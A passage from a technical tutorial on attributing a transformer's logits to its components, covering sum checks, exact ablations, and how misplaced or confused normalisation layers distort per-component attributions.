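A gap of about 50% does not justify ignoring norm placement. At a given token, the fixed scale is the same for every component, so it doesn't change their shares of the logit. A missing output norm distorted the example above by a factor of 16, and missing post-norm divisors distorted it by a factor of 13. Both errors favour some layers over others.

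### Checking the sum

The first check is to add up all the contributions and constants and compare the total with the model's own logit. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, did this for every prompt when they studied how Qwen3-4B learns made-up labels from examples. They split the difference between the logits of the right and wrong labels into parts, and the sum of the parts matched the model's own value with a mean error of 0.045. This error may be mostly rounding, because they ran the model in bfloat16. But the average difference was only 0.68 on prompts with twelve examples, so a mistake of a few percent could go unnoticed. Running the check in 32-bit precision makes it stricter.

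Repeating the check inside each sublayer helps. The heads' contributions, plus any bias, should add up to the contribution of the vector that the sublayer adds to the stream. If they add up in a pre-norm model but not in the checkpoint, the first thing to look for is an output norm that the analysis left out. The investigator should test many tokens, because errors in different components can cancel at a single token.

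Attributions can add up to the correct total even when the individual attributions are wrong. An investigator might subtract the stream before each sublayer from the stream after it and treat the difference as the sublayer's output. These differences add up to the final stream under any placement, so a check of the total always passes. But in a post-norm model, each difference also includes the norm's rescaling of everything written earlier. In the example with a divisor of 1.118, the norm removes about 11% of the old stream, and this method would attribute that removal to the newest sublayer.

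The sum can also be correct when LayerNorm and RMSNorm have been confused. If the final stream has a mean of zero, both formulas give the same total, but the contributions of individual parts differ if those parts have nonzero means that cancel. For example, using the wrong formula would shift the contributions of two parts with means of 2 and −2 by equal and opposite amounts.

### Checking by ablation

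A second check removes one component and looks at what happens to the logit. To make the comparison exact, the investigator has to stop everything else from reacting:

1. Run the model normally and save the output of every sublayer and the scale of every norm.
2. Run it again with one component's output set to zero at the point where the component produces it, before any output norm.
3. Keep the saved outputs of all other components and the saved scales of all norms.
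4. Compare the fall in the logit with the component's contribution.

The two numbers should agree apart from rounding, provided both calculations treat the means the same way. If the attribution centres each part, the second run has to recompute the means in the norms. If the attribution collects the means in a separate term, as Mickus and colleagues do, the second run has to keep the saved means.

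Subtracting the component from the final stream tests only the final gain and the centring, because it skips every norm between the component and the end of the network. In a post-norm model, this test would wrongly confirm the pre-norm formula that the investigator wanted to test.

An ordinary ablation, in which the rest of the model can change in response, can't show whether the guessed norm is right either. In Gao and Gao's study, removing twenty heads that look up the matching label lowered the margin between the two labels by 0.74. Most of these heads are in layers 21 to 29, where attention directly contributed only 0.14. The two figures can differ this much even when the norm is right, because later heads and MLPs read what these heads write and pass much of it on to the logits. Gao and Gao point out that an exact sum is only an accounting identity, and they use ablations to test which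 heads the model needs.

| Wrong guess | Sum check | Ablation check with everything else fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Final gain missing or misread | exposes it | exposes it |
| Output norm skipped for heads | exposes it | exposes it |
| Post-norm model split with the pre-norm formula, using raw outputs | exposes it | exposes it |
| Post-norm model split by subtracting successive streams | misses it | exposes it |
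| RMSNorm used for LayerNorm when the final mean is zero | misses it | exposes it if the component's own mean isn't zero |
| A bias or a whole component left out | exposes it | misses it, unless the investigator tests that part |
| Wrong norm in the program that runs the model | misses it | misses it |

The mistake in the last row is the most serious for someone who wrote the program without a configuration. As with the logit lens, a comparison with logits recorded from the original model would expose it.
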